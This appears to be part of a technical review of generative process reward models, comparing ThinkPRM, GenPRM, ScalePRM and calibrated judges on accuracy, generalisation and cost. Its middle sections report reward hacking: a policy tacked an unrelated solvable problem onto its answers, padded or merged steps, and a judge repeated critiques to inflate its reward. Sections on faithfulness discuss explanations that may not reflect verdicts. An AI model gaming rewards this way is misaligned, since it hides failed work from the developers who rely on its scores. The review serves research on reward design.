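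*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which writes one long check of a solution, without code, and labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" as it goes. To get training data, the researchers had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that had a usable format and a moderate length and agreed with the human label on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels. Without this training, reasoning models were unreliable checkers. They sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift their F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

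Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on 23,000 examples, all based on MATH training problems, with checks written by QwQ-32B. They labelled the steps using rollouts, counting a step as correct if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. They then discarded every solution on which a judge model disagreed with any of these labels, which removed about half.

### Accuracy with fewer labels

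These are the ProcessBench results for GenPRM and the Qwen team's step scorers:

| Model | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 7B model with GenPRM's data, verdicts only | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen step scorer 7B | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen step scorer 72B | 78.3 | – |

With the same training data, writing out the check raised the result by 15 points. But the smaller Qwen scorer comes within two points of GenPRM 7B without writing anything. GenPRM's narrow lead also depends on the 80% threshold for labels. With a threshold of 10% or 50%, it would have scored 73.5, the same as the Qwen scorer, and Zhao and colleagues compared the thresholds on ProcessBench itself. The lead with eight checks is more convincing, because GenPRM 7B then beats a step scorer ten times its size.

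Most of the benefit came from the analysis in words. With eight checks, a version trained on analyses alone scored 78.8 and one trained on programs alone scored 69.6, compared with 80.5 for one trained on both.

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM's base model as a discriminative step scorer on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat that scorer by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench with about 1% of the labels. The result required more training than the label count suggests, because ThinkPRM and GenPRM both started from reasoning models and learned to imitate a strong reasoning model's checks. QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training examples, scores higher when prompted than any version of GenPRM.

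Writing out reasoning does not always make a scorer more accurate. In *ScalePRM*, a 14-billion-parameter model that gave only verdicts on the steps scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one that also wrote reasons scored 65.7. Both started from a general-purpose model that had not learned to reason at length, which may be why writing reasons did not improve accuracy.

### Beyond mathematics

ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it beat the step scorer trained on PRM800K by 8 points on a subset of GPQA that Khalifa and colleagues describe as physics, and by 4.5 points on a subset of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Mathematical step scorers had also done fairly well in both subjects, so these results do not show that ThinkPRM would work in law or history.

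In the comparison over 14 subjects, however, the generative process model only matched the step scorer. Its checks came from a different model and training procedure than ThinkPRM's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but this one does show that writing a check is not enough for an advantage outside mathematics. GenPRM's ability to run code might help with programming, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

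### Added problems, extra steps and merged steps

*ScalePRM* used its reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems. The reward models had learned from a larger model's step verdicts, which were decided by majority vote over 16 checks without using known answers. In the simplest design, the reward model checked the steps and then judged the final answer, and the policy received a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

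The policy learned to end its answers with a different problem that it could solve. One question asked how many minutes a walk took, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a matrix by −1/2. It received the full reward because the reward model judged the added matrix problem. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave a final verdict without checking the steps failed later, at about update 400.

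The researchers stopped this with format rules. A solution had to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer, or its reward was zero.

Other designs also rewarded individual steps, and each had its own exploit. The first added the share of steps marked correct to the final verdict:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where *k* of the *n* steps are marked correct and *y* is the verdict. Suppose the verdict is "No" and one step is marked wrong. A ten-step solution earns 0.36, while the same solution split into 40 steps earns 0.39. Under GRPO, even such a small advantage can matter. In one example, the policy solved a problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with the same right answer. It had turned simple arithmetic into several separate lines.

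A more selective design rewarded only correct steps in solutions that did better than average, and penalised only wrong steps in those that did worse. It also led to solutions with more and more steps. The reward model missed most errors in very long solutions, so distinguishing right steps from wrong ones had little effect.

In a third design, each of a solution's *K* steps earned +1/*K* or −1/*K*, and the policy wrote each solution as one step. The paper attributes this to the division by *K*, but a fully correct solution earns a total of 1 however many steps it has. The stronger incentive comes from the baseline, which subtracts the average step reward once for every step. Cheng and colleagues had traced the same exploit to this kind of baseline.

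*ScalePRM* mentions step penalties as a remedy for the last two designs but does not define them. For its main results, it used the final verdict with the format rules. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with the last column calculated from the paper's separate results:

| Reward in training | One greedy attempt | Mean of 16 sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
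| Answer checks | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verdict, no written reasons | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The reward model that wrote out its reasoning scored worse on ProcessBench but was better for training, and it outperformed answer checking on all six benchmarks. In a separate comparison over three benchmarks, the selective design scored highest, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone.

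These results show that a generative reward model can train a policy well once its known exploits are blocked. *ScalePRM* describes the exploits as unique to generative reward models, but policies trained with step scorers had also split and merged steps. Written checks do have one practical advantage, which is that a developer who read them could have noticed that they discussed the wrong problem, but couldn't have seen this from a reward of 1.0.

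### A judge that repeated its critiques

Reward hacking can also affect written reasons when developers reward them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique two responses and choose the better one. A correct choice earned a reward, and a critique that made the same main points as a human critique earned an additional process reward. Another language model measured the overlap.

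The researchers first tried recall, the share of points in the human critique that the judge's critique also covered. Adding points can never lower recall, so the judge wrote far too many. They then used an F1 score, which also penalises points that are not in the human critique. In longer training runs, the judge began to repeat identical critiques and its text became excessively long. The process reward rose, but the judge's choices got worse. In response, the researchers told the measuring model to look for repeated arguments first.

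This judge compares complete responses and does not check individual steps. But the failure closely resembles padding, except that a reward model writes the extra text.

### Does the written reason cause the verdict?

A written check can be useful even if it did not cause the verdict. If the check of step 3 states that the tax should apply to 60 euros, a reader can compare that claim with the question. The check can also reveal doubt that a bare score of 0.9 would hide. In one ThinkPRM example, a solution concludes that removing a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. The check expresses doubt about this, goes through which faces disappear and which appear, and accepts the step. The same doubt reappears after the check approves the last step.

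However, a developer needs to know what produced the verdict to predict when the model will fail. The model might reject step 3 because its wording is unusual and then write a plausible mathematical objection. According to *Lie to Me*, researchers usually test for this in reasoning models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and measuring how the answer changes. For the coat problem, a researcher could change "the tax applies to the reduced price" in the check to "the tax applies to the original price". If the verdict stayed "incorrect", the stated reason probably had little influence on it.

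Zhao and colleagues came closest to such a test with GenPRM. When they left out the analysis but kept the program and its output, the result with eight checks fell from 80.5 to 66.5. The verdicts therefore depend on the analysis, but this does not show that they depend on the particular objection it contains. Neither *GenPRM* nor *ScalePRM* reports the effect of altering that objection.

Research on related models suggests that a scorer's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its score. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) links written explanations to claims that a program can verify. It finds that a model's activations can contain information that its explanation does not faithfully reflect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a causal framework for detecting after-the-fact justifications by language models that judge summaries. It also recounts earlier findings that models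 often use a hint to reach an answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found that even strong judges often made the right choice with a flawed critique. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. They measured flaws by comparing critiques with human ones, so a valid point that no human had made could count as a flaw. Guessing correctly is also easier when choosing between two responses than when locating the first mistake among ten steps. But the same problem can enter a step checker's training data. Khalifa and colleagues selected checks by their verdicts, not their reasoning, and acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain.

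Rewarding convincing explanations may not fix these weaknesses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that a reward model receives only the text, not the computation that produced it, so it may score a plausible explanation above a faithful one.

### Scores for named criteria

A reward model can also give separate scores for several stated criteria. In *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare good and bad outputs and describe the differences. They turn these descriptions into criteria arranged in a tree, with general criteria above more specific ones. For each new step, the method selects the relevant criteria and scores the step on each.

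To choose training pairs, the researchers use Pareto dominance. One step dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose three versions of the tax step have these invented scores:

| Version | Uses the right price | Calculates correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A dominates B, so they can form a training pair. A does not dominate C, which scores higher for calculation. Using only pairs in which one version dominates the other avoids having to weight the criteria, but it excludes pairs in which one version has a serious fault and a trivial advantage.

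Yin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, and good performance on tasks unlike the training data. Choosing criteria to suit each step could help in subjects where correctness is only part of quality. Separate scores for named criteria are easier to interpret than one overall score, although a low score for "uses the right price" doesn't prove that the price caused the low score.

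### A calibrated probability without a written check

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* keeps the explicit question but not the written answer. Its judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, reads a solution and a question such as "Is this step correct?" and gives each possible answer a probability in a single pass. The method asks each question with the options in two orders and averages the results, since the order can affect them. It then adjusts the probability *p*:

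$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

For judging final answers, the researchers fitted *a* = 1.036 and *b* = −0.556 on 1,024 labelled responses, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

The paper compares the judge with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen step scorer on ProcessBench. Each method could use 100 labelled solutions to calibrate its scores and set a threshold:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
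|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen step scorer, 7B | 81.1 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| Same base model as the judge, ordinary probabilities | 72.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 68.2 |
| Calibrated judge, 26B | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |

The judge was not trained on step labels, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. But it is almost four times as large as the step scorer and has a newer base model. The comparison also leaves out the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, which has a slightly higher published average.

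The researchers also tested whether the judge located real errors in 800 failed solutions by a small policy. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step the judge flagged, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after. The flagged steps therefore reduced the chance of success, although the judge does not output a reason for flagging them.

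Training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with the judge's probability as the reward for final answers raised its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards from answer checks raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards to 72.8%. The paper reports no sign of hacking, but training lasted only 100 updates, and some of the exploits described earlier appeared much later.

The method was less reliable on problems that the policy usually failed, where the average reward was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were right. Calibration also varied by subject. Before adjustment, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in mathematics, 76% on GPQA and 74% in programming.

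For hard problems, the researchers added partial credit for progress, measured as the expected share of steps before the first error. This could reward padding. If the third of five steps is wrong, the share is 40%, but adding ten correct filler steps before the mistake raises it to 80%. The policy did not exploit this in 50 updates. Solutions were slightly shorter when the researchers combined the credit with answer checks than when they used answer checks alone.

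### The cost of a check

A step scorer's main remaining advantage is that it takes little compute to run. It scores every step in a single pass over the solution, while a generative model must write its check one token at a time.

| Method | Work for one solution |
|---|---|
| Step scorer | One pass, no writing |
| Calibrated judge, asked for the first error | Two passes, no writing |
| Calibrated judge, asked about every step | Two passes per step, no writing |
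| ThinkPRM | A written check of about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| GenPRM with eight checks | Eight analyses and programs per step |

Suppose a policy writes 64 solutions of 500 tokens each, or 32,000 tokens in total. A 3,000-token check of each solution would add 192,000 tokens. If the policy and the checker are the same size, about the same amount of compute could instead generate another 384 solutions for a majority vote.

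A large judge can slow training considerably even without writing out its reasoning. Scoring 256 answers took the calibrated judge 146 seconds, or 43% of the time for one update. On hard problems, each update took about 4 minutes with answer checks, but 13.5 minutes when querying the judge about both the answer and the first error.

Generative models can need less training. ThinkPRM needed only 1,000 selected checks, and fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version took four and a half hours on one graphics processor. Someone who scores few solutions may therefore use less compute overall with a generative model, but the compute needed to run it grows with every solution. Zhao and colleagues measured this trade-off on AMC competition problems. With a small token budget, generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than checking solutions with GenPRM, which was the better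 use of tokens only when the budget was large.
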